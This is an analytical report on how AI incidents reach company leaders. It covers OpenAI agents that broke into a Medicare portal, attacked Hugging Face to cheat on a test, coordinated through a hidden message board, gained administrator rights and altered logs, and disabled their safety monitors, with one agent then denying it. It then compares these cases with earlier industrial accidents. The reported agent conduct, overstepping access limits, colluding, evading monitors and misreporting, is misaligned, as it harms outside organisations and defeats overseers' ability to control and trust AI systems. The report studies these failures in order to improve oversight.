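These cases can't show how often such incidents happen, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices and discloses it. Most also involved internal agents, many of which had fewer safeguards than customers' products have. Counting incidents can also mislead, because one testing contractor's mistake led to four of them at two companies. Meta said the contractor had wrongly given one of its models internet access, and Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its own models to the same error (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

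### Three months to reach Canberra

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data from it. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces how news of the breach spread, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in parliament.

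| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody, until OpenAI searched its old records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | At first nobody who had read the email, then staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |

The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard of the breach only then, about 92 days after it happened. More than half of that time may have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew. The company found the breach in a review of billions of past runs, so the evidence had existed for weeks without anyone looking at it. A stricter reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened the delay before discovery, since these deadlines usually start when someone discovers the incident.

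The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the security team had already documented the breach. In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the late disclosure. The complaint is fair, but about a tenth of the delay occurred inside the government. OpenAI had sent its email at 2.42 am to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody acted on it for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming that the weakness existed, although OpenAI had said in the email that one of its models had already used it.

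A developer can't agree on an emergency contact with every organisation its agents might reach, but it can phone the national cybersecurity agency as well as sending an email, and open the email with the words "our agent entered your system".

### Known in May, unknown in July

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a difficult cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report show that staff had come across parts of the problem well before then.

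| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to a test in which agents were using the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert revealed that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and blocked the known weakness |
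| 7 July | Leaders still did not understand the significance of the message board | Resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the day before that someone had hacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the hack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 to 20 July | A third alert, and then stolen passwords that matched Hugging Face's findings | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The staff on duty on 27 June knew the most important fact, which was that agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages. Eight days later, the leaders handling the second alert fixed a technical weakness and let the tests resume without knowing that fact or grasping its importance. Their position was much like that of someone reading the retailer's four refund payments without a complaint number. A single incident file linking the May observation to both alerts would have given them a better basis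 for deciding whether to restart.

OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI says it has no evidence that one such episode, on 26 May, was connected to the hack Hugging Face announced in July.

After the breach, OpenAI restricted access to the model responsible for most of the activity, paused some training and extended its monitoring to internal tests. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue after an alert because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because anyone who wants to continue has to produce evidence.

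OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause, which still leaves time for some damage. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly 290 an hour. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if staff don't respond.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors with hindsight from this incident, so their success on it is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. Alerts had also reached staff on 27 June and 5 July without preventing the breach.

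### Warnings that did reach executives

OpenAI's account mostly concerns information that failed to reach the right people. On 29 September, however, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach to warn that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. The Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concern, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

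OpenAI had published its own account a month earlier, acknowledging that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It said that in hindsight some signals should have led to an earlier response, and that it was still reviewing its procedures.

Both accounts could be true, because the emails concerned monitoring in general and the May observation concerned particular agents. But they call for different fixes. Clearer escalation rules would have helped the team that noticed the message board, but would have done little for the two employees whose warning had already reached the executives. A written record of their objection and the executives' answer, with a right to send both to the board, would have helped them more. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that could have received these documents. The committee oversaw the review of the breach,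 as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July.

The outside investigators were not asked to establish which failure mattered more. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excluded every warning before the tests resumed. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, of its own investigation and of its planned repairs.

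The investigators, who took no payment, had good access within those limits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and spoke to staff. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board that week and 700 had joined the attack. This is strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't explain why people at OpenAI let the tests continue.

### Reports to people outside the company

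California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hundreds of agents had attacked another company, but the law makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

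In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach, blaming a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). The state's AI safety law had given officials no right to an early report, but another branch of the state government could still sue four months later.

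GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, makes seven recommendations for closing such gaps. The table applies each one to the year's incidents.

| Recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Officials might have heard in May or June that agents were reaching the internet without permission |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The rules would apply to the agents behind both breaches |
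| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have examined the warnings from before 7 July |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent did something | Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI before announcing a hack by unknown AI models |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Other developers could also search their old runs, as OpenAI did to find the Medicare breach |
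| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI might have told Australia sooner |
| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weaknesses |

The case for covering internal tests is very strong, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not the agents were part of a product. It is harder to decide whether to cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, but notes that an AI incident had no agreed definition as of July 2025. A broad definition could overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. If one run in a million contained a near miss, a developer would have 1,000 to report for every billion runs. A workable rule might require an immediate report whenever an agent enters an outside system without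 permission, and a quarterly count of lesser events.

A developer that publishes a long account of its own failures gives opposing lawyers useful material, which discourages candour. But if prompt reporting brought immunity, a careless developer could escape liability simply by reporting quickly. Legislators could instead bar courts from using the report as evidence, while letting the injured party prove the same facts from other records.

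Investigators also need more than a log of what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into factors in the system, factors in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood its task. All three were present in the Hugging Face case. Training had rewarded similar cheating, a shared service let agents exchange messages, and many agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Some already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, trying to make that answer look legitimate. An investigator with only the activity log could have found the attack but not the role of training. The paper recommends that investigators also have access to system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

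### Fewer alerts from a worse system

The two breaches left accurate records that people read late or didn't act on. A monitoring record can also be misleading from the start. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One of them later denied doing so. OpenAI had also seen agents start software with monitoring switched off in several other cases.

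OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The agents might have followed their instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the company didn't class the cases among its most severe. Under either explanation, an executive who reads a monthly count of alerts can't tell whether an absence of alerts means that nothing was wrong or that the monitor was switched off. The report should therefore give the share of sessions that the monitor covered. It also helps to send a harmless test event through each monitor every day and treat a missing alert as a fault.

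An indicator can also be misleading while the monitor is running. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the activity. During the run, the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An executive report that gave only the overall rate would not have shown this increase.

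Even a separate count of serious cases would depend on how many of them the monitor detects:

recorded problems = actual problems × share that the monitor detects

The recorded number can fall because the system has improved or because the monitor has got worse at detecting problems. Suppose the retailer's refund agent sometimes takes a shortcut by closing a complaint without checking the customer's order, and a monitor searches the agent's written reasoning for signs of this. In one quarter, the agent takes 200 shortcuts and the monitor detects 160. The retailer then retrains the agent and accidentally penalises it for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, so it mentions fewer. In the next quarter, the agent takes 220 shortcuts, but the monitor detects only 60. The executive report shows a fall of 62.5 per cent, although the true number has risen by 10 per cent.

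Internal audit could discover this from the order system's own list of every time the agent opened an order, which doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Each quarter, auditors check a random sample of closed complaints against that list until they have found 50 shortcuts, then count how many of the 50 the monitor flagged. Suppose it flagged 40 in the first quarter and 14 in the second. Dividing the recorded numbers by these detection rates gives estimates of 160 / 0.80 = 200 shortcuts in the first quarter and 60 / 0.28 = about 214 in the second. The second estimate is rough, because 14 out of 50 is compatible with a detection rate of 17 to 42 per cent, which would mean about 140 to 340 shortcuts. But it is precise enough to show that the fall to 60 recorded shortcuts can't be presented as an improvement.

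Detection rates may also decline without any accident in training. If a newer model solves more problems without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning has less information to use. That would weaken OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach, because the response relies heavily on monitoring written reasoning. A detection rate measured on last year's model is therefore weak evidence of the rate on this year's. Evidence packs should record which model the monitor was watching, and when and how its detection rate was last measured.

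### A replacement model needs its own evidence

Two models from the same company may behave very differently. OpenAI was testing both an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol when the Hugging Face breach happened, but Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. That figure doesn't give either model's rate of this activity per run, because the two may not have had the same number of runs.

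If the retailer moved its refund agent to a cheaper model, its old test results would become stale even if the supplier and the agent's instructions stayed the same. The retailer should run new tests before the switch.

A small test would detect the largest differences. If the new model cheated in 60 per cent of test runs, and the runs were independent, a ten-run test would show no cheating only about once in 9,500 attempts. Detecting smaller differences takes more runs. A model that cheated in 4 per cent of runs would show no cheating in about two-thirds of ten-run tests, but in only 1.7 per cent of 100-run tests.

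Changing a model's instructions can affect its behavior as much as changing the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during the cybersecurity exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about the product, but a good result for the product is not evidence of how the same model behaves in a bare test environment.

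New tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways earlier tests hadn't detected. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. By the company's account, evidence from use led to a decision within the same project, as it should have in the message board case. The retailer could likewise give a new model only a small share of complaints at first, with a human approving every refund.

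### Records that an agent can't change

An agent shouldn't be able to alter the records that people use to judge it. Greenblatt reports that agents in the July tests altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators didn't see them change the source of the transcripts. Keeping a second copy on the same network may not be enough, because those agents had gained administrator rights over a shared service. The retailer should send the refund agent's records to an append-only store with separate passwords. The agent also shouldn't have permission to turn the monitor on or off. If an agent needs to change monitoring software as part of its job, one person should approve the change and another should confirm afterwards that alerts still work.

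Several sources are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose one monitor misses 30 per cent of shortcuts and a second, independent monitor also misses 30 per cent. Together they would miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But if both monitors read the same written reasoning, they may miss the same shortcuts, and the combined figure could stay near 30 per cent. The order system, the bank's payment list and customers' complaints are a better combination for the retailer because none depends on what the agent reports about itself. Hugging Face was an independent source of this kind for OpenAI. It announced the hack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

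When sources disagree, the executive report should state the disagreement and how confident the organisation is in the result. For the invented shortcuts, the entry might read: "The monitor flagged 60 cases. Audit checks suggest there were 140 to 340. Confidence is low, because the monitor missed 36 of the 50 cases that auditors found." The retailer could also suspend the agent's permission to pay refunds if the monitor flags fewer than half of the known cases, however few alerts there have been, and restore it once the monitor works again.

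## Accidents in other industries where leaders were not told

Judges and official investigators can often obtain the minutes, emails and test results that companies keep private. Some older accidents therefore show what leaders knew in more detail than any AI incident so far. The four below involved an ice-cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer, a space agency and an air force, and in each, reporting to decision-makers failed at a different point.

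### Ten listeria reports

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, infected customers with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, the company had hygiene testing, outside auditors and regular reports from management to the board. But a shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's minutes and sued the directors. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and Marchand said the minutes for that year mentioned none of them (VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary). The board also had no food safety committee,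 according to the allegations listed by the law firm Willkie (2019). On this account, nothing required anyone to tell the directors when tests found listeria.

Blue Bell had at least nominally complied with federal food rules. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* quotes the court's holding that this did not imply that the board had a system for monitoring food safety. Similarly, an AI developer could send a regulator every document the law requires while its own directors learn nothing from them.

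### What directors owe

About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what US directors must do. Under the 1996 *Caremark* ruling, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and oversee systems for monitoring the company. They can breach this duty by having no such system or by consciously ignoring a warning from one, but not through carelessness alone. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) explains that directors are liable only for sustained or systematic failures.

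Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and most fail early. In *Marchand* itself the court called such a claim "difficult to plead and ultimately to prove out" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2019). In an earlier Delaware case, *Stone v. Ritter*, the directors were not liable even though employees may have failed to report problems to them, because the board had a way of checking compliance and had received no warning signs. Delaware judges also dismissed a suit against the directors of General Motors, whose system for reporting defects had failed for five years to alert them to deadly ignition switches. A board can therefore meet its legal duty with a reporting system that works badly, so the duty is a poor guide to how good an executive report should be.

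*Marchand* did not establish that Blue Bell's directors had fallen short of even this minimum. The Supreme Court revived the suit, which a lower court had dismissed, because the alleged facts, if true, supported an inference of bad faith. The case went to trial in February 2026, the first *Caremark* claim ever to do so. The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that leaders regularly reviewed food safety and sanitation reports, that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, and that managers could walk into his office at any time (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). The judge pressed the company's leaders on what they had known about contamination and when, and appeared particularly interested in the US Army's complaints about plant sanitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

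In early April, before any verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony had "raised the court's eyebrows" about how the company reported warning signs. Whatever the verdict, an open-door policy is a weak substitute for a reporting rule, because it works only if a manager recognises that a result is serious and is willing to bring it to the boss.

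### Reports with the wrong kind of safety

Boeing's directors received many reports, but these contained very little about whether the aircraft were safe. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, because the aircraft tended to pitch up.

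*In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed a *Caremark* claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The facts come from the shareholders' complaint and from internal documents that Boeing had to give them. The law firm Kramer Levin points out that the court accepted the allegations as true only for this ruling. The directors disputed that they had lacked an oversight system.

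No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general and every year reviewed a "comprehensive view" of the company's main risks, collected from all its business units. In practice, this review dealt mainly with production and finances. The committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX at any point from the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it.

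In other board papers, "safety" usually meant injuries to factory workers. This is the confusion between personal and process safety that Hopkins describes. After the second crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, added safety figures to the monthly report for the first time, but even these included lost workdays, recordable injuries and near misses. Directors would have learned nothing from those reports about the risk of a third crash.

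Boeing employees' warnings about the aircraft went to a Safety Review Board run by middle managers, which had no link to the company's board of directors. Some warnings also changed as they were passed up the company. In July 2018 the department that tests aircraft wrote to executives about "considerable pressure" over production schedules. It also warned that safety margins were eroding because the average experience of senior production pilots was declining. An employee relations director forwarded the letter to Boeing's chief engineer, but described it mainly as a request for more pay and benefits.

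Muilenburg did not email the board until a week after the first crash. His message was half a page long, did not mention MCAS and concluded that the fleet was safe. Meanwhile the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that without a correction MCAS would cause about one fatal crash every two to three years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two accidents was 11 to 17 per cent. Any director could have understood such a figure, but none of the messages to the board that Zurn describes from those months included it.

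Muilenburg did offer the directors a telephone briefing on 23 November. In his prepared notes, he explained MCAS and a planned software change, but also defended what Boeing had told pilots. Attendance was optional and nobody kept minutes, so it is hard to know what the directors heard or asked. The agenda for the board's two-day December meeting allowed five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and ten for compliance risks. In February, two weeks before the second crash, the directors decided to postpone any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

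One director, Arthur Collins, then proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, where he had been a director, began with product safety. In April 2019 Boeing's board spent more than two hours on the 737 MAX and set up a committee on aircraft policies. By October, executives and directors were receiving product safety reports. The board could evidently have had this information years earlier if it had asked.

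### Missing minutes

The shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages. Zurn reasoned that if those documents contained no evidence in the directors' favour on some point, it was fair to infer that no such evidence existed. At this stage, a board that had discussed safety carefully but kept no record would therefore have looked like one that had never discussed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recommends that directors document their oversight in a form they can later show to shareholders.

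That advice is sensible, but it comes from lawyers who defend companies, and it could encourage boards to write minutes for a future court. A minute that reads "The board discussed safety" would help in a lawsuit, but the next director would learn nothing from it. A useful minute would record the question asked, the answer, and what the board decided to do.

The parties settled the Boeing case before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary. Meta's leaders settled another oversight claim for $190 million, and those of Cencora, a drug distributor, settled one for $111 million, Bloomberg Government reports. Such sums give boards a strong reason to set up reporting systems, but they don't show that the directors broke the law, because defendants may also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Delaware's legislators have responded to the growing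 number of claims by limiting the internal documents that investors can see. That protects companies from speculative searches of their records, but it will also make it harder for outsiders to learn what a board was told.

### A slide about foam

NASA's managers heard about the foam that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia, but the account they received gave them little idea of how uncertain the engineers were.

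On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a program based on tests with much smaller pieces, and presented the results on 24 January. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager would probably take this to mean that the heat-resistant tiles had a margin of safety. The slide gave the sizes in small type near the bottom. The engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, and the tests had used pieces of 3 cubic inches. The foam was 640 times as large, so the tests were hardly evidence about this impact.

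The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main report, published in August 2003, included Edward Tufte's analysis of the slide. Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, criticised the reassuring title, the position of the key fact, and the use of "significant" and "significantly" five times with different meanings. The board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were in danger. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. On the morning the slide was presented, a manager summarised the engineering analysis aloud for the team in charge of the mission and left out still more of the doubt. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

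The slide was only part of the problem. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers had stopped the request, so the analysis was partly guesswork. The investigators also found that the engineers in effect had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone should have had to prove it was safe. The investigators thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. The briefing took place on the ninth day of the flight, so pictures taken in the first week would probably have helped the crew more than a better slide.

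The slide's fault is still easy to repeat. Suppose the retailer's engineers had tested the refund agent on complaints with up to four payments, and then reported on the fraud that involved 400. The title "Tests indicate that the limit is conservative" might be true of the tests, but "This fraud was 100 times larger than anything we tested" would be better, because an executive who reads only the title would learn that the evidence doesn't apply.

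### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air duct. A safety case completed for the aircraft the year before was meant to find this kind of danger.

The official review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case and gave its customer the impression that the work was finished, although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The safety case rated a fuel leak in the relevant area as improbable, but the RAF's own inquiry into the accident found an average of about 40 fuel leaks a year across the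 fleet. Anyone who compared the rating with the maintenance records could have seen the contradiction.

The Ministry of Defence's project team and QinetiQ, a company hired as independent adviser, should also have noticed. The project team managed the work inadequately, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for a fatal flaw, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

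The review also criticised military safety cases in general. Several of its complaints apply to evidence packs too, and the right-hand column gives invented examples.

| Haddon-Cave's criticism | How it could happen with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Excessive length and obscure language | The pack has 600 pages, and no director can find the split refunds |
| Routine outsourcing, with little input from operators | A consultant writes the pack without talking to anyone who handles complaints |
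| Searches through old documents in place of a fresh look at the aircraft | The team files last year's test results and doesn't try to split a refund today |
| Audits that check only the process | An auditor confirms that every form has a signature |
| A conclusion assumed from the start | The team begins with "the agent is safe" and collects support for it |
| No updates after completion | The supplier changes the model and the pack stays the same |

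Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and bringing the work back in-house. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. A fully home-grown case is hard for a deployer that buys its model, since only the supplier knows how it trained the model. But the retailer's own staff can still list the ways the agent could lose money.

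### Does arguing for safety make people blind?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the problem is more basic than poor execution, because asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. They will look for evidence that supports the conclusion, and in a complex system they can nearly always find some. Leveson would instead have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, starting early in the design, when changes are still cheap. On this view, an independent reviewer who is brought in at the end to check a finished argument loses much of the advantage of independence.

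Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Tim Kelly, who helped develop a widely used notation for them, published his own list of failings in 2008, a year before Haddon-Cave's review. One was the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a fault because redesign would cost too much. But defenders reply that confirmation bias exists under every system of regulation. An engineer who fills in a checklist also wants the product to pass, and a checklist contains no reasoning for a reviewer to challenge. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) for actively searching for defeaters, the doubts that could undo a claim. A safety case that includes such a search uses a good part of Leveson's method.

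People still disagree about whether employees will really search for hazards when their employer wants a product approved. The Nimrod accident is strong evidence that they may not, even with a paid independent adviser. It is weaker evidence against safety cases themselves, because BAE's team ignored basic facts that any competent method would have brought up. Neither side can point to a controlled comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases. For an evidence pack, the simplest precaution is to have different people write the claims and the list of ways the system could fail. The person writing the list should have a bonus that doesn't depend on the launch, and should finish it before reading the claims.

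### Aircraft and AI models

Among these accidents, the closest parallel to AI involves Boeing's MCAS software. Boeing sent the FAA a safety assessment of MCAS in 2014. In 2016 it changed the software so that it could activate at low speeds, but didn't update the assessment, which left the FAA relying on outdated evidence. An AI deployer may make several major changes a year, compared with Boeing's one in several years, and each is a chance to repeat this mistake.

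Aviation differs from AI mainly in having better statistics on failures. Airlines fly many nearly identical aircraft for decades and report faults to a common regulator. Between 2004 and 2019, the FAA received more than 216 reports about failures of the type of sensor that MCAS relied on. After an accident, such records help a regulator estimate how likely another one is. AI models rarely stay in use long enough to build a comparable record, and results from one use may not apply to another, as OpenAI's test of attacks on infrastructure showed. A director should therefore be suspicious of a single accident rate for "the model", and should ask which use it describes and how old the data are.

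AI systems also have some advantages over aircraft. Engineers can run a copy of an agent through the same emergency thousands of times, which would be impossible with a real aircraft. They can record every action at little cost, and a deployer can usually switch off one function, such as refunds, within minutes. An aviation executive has a strong reason to wait for certainty, because grounding a fleet strands passengers and is very expensive, but a retailer whose staff can pay refunds by hand for a week has little reason to wait.

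Communication failures depend least on the technology. A board that bad news doesn't reach will miss a dangerous model for the same reasons that it would miss listeria. But these four cases can't show how often such failures lead to accidents, because inquiries rarely examine companies where nothing went wrong. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 companies have no safety committee on their boards, and every company has the same 1 per cent chance of a serious accident. Six of the ten expected accidents would happen at companies without a committee. An inquiry into any of those six could truthfully report that the company had no committee, even though having one would not have changed the risk. Zurn mentions six airlines whose boards had safety committees or similar controls, but doesn't compare their safety records with those of airlines that had none.

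Hindsight also distorts these cases. Ten reports of listeria look damning after three deaths, but judging how alarming they were at the time would require knowing how many other food companies had ten positive tests and no outbreak.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a well-known success that both Haddon-Cave and Leveson admire. It started in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. Before a submarine can dive without restrictions, the programme requires "objective quality evidence" for each critical part, meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The Navy has also improved its designs, construction and training since 1963, so it is hard to say how much the evidence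 requirement contributed.

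## Surveys and field experiments on audits and board reporting

Inquiries study companies that have had an accident, while surveys also cover companies that haven't. Field experiments can show what a change in auditing causes, because the change is assigned at random. The surveys of boards are weak evidence about AI reporting. The experiments provide much stronger evidence, but they concern pollution and workplace injuries.

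### What the largest companies disclose

*Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports that 48 per cent of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, cited AI risk as part of their boards' oversight in 2025, up from 16 per cent in 2024. The often-quoted 48 per cent is based on the 80 companies on the list that had filed annual reports and proxy statements (documents for shareholders who are about to vote) by 31 July 2025, so it represents about 38 companies. EY counted a company if it disclosed a focus on AI in the part of its proxy statement about risk oversight. Some merely listed AI among many risks, while a few gave it a subsection of its own.

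EY also looked for descriptions of how management reports to the board, which are more relevant to executive reports. Few companies described this reporting for AI, though nearly all did for cybersecurity.

| What companies disclosed in 2025 | AI | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee oversees the subject | 40% | 96% |
| Something about how management reports to the board | 16% | 100% |
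| How often management reports | 9% | 99% |
| Which manager reports | 8% | 89% |

The law probably explains much of this difference. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has required listed companies to describe how their boards learn about cybersecurity risks. It has no matching rule for AI, so some boards may receive good AI reports that their companies never mention in public. Cybersecurity disclosures can also be vague. Although 99 per cent of the companies described how often management reports, many used words such as "regularly", and only 60 per cent specified at least yearly or quarterly reports.

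A company can also disclose oversight that achieves nothing. Boeing could truthfully have told shareholders that its audit committee oversaw risk during the years when the committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, quotes Meta's statement that its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees AI development and the related risks. A shareholder can learn from that statement which directors are responsible, but not whether they have ever seen a failed test.

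### Ten respondents and "15 per cent of boards"

The second figure is less reliable than the first. *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, 2025), an article from the consultancy McKinsey, states that only about 15 per cent of boards receive AI-related metrics, but its footnote credits this figure to a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership organisation.

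In NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 10 of the 65 people who answered a question about their board's AI oversight activities (15.4 per cent) chose "Established metrics for management reporting". The share of boards that receive metrics may be different, because a board may receive figures that management selected, or may have established metrics but not yet seen any results. Even if the 65 were a random sample, the true share that had established metrics could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8 to 26 per cent.

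The respondents also all served on the boards of private companies. When NACD asked people at listed companies the same question for its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), only 9 of 146 (6 per cent) chose that answer. Because McKinsey refers simply to "boards", its readers can't tell that there were two surveys to choose from, or that one gave less than half the figure of the other.

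In both surveys, about 62 per cent of respondents said their board had set aside time for all its members to discuss AI, so many boards seem to discuss it without having decided which figures management should report. Only 17 per cent of respondents at private companies and 23 per cent at listed ones said their board had conducted an audit to find out where the company uses AI. Without such an audit, a board can't know which systems are missing from its reports.

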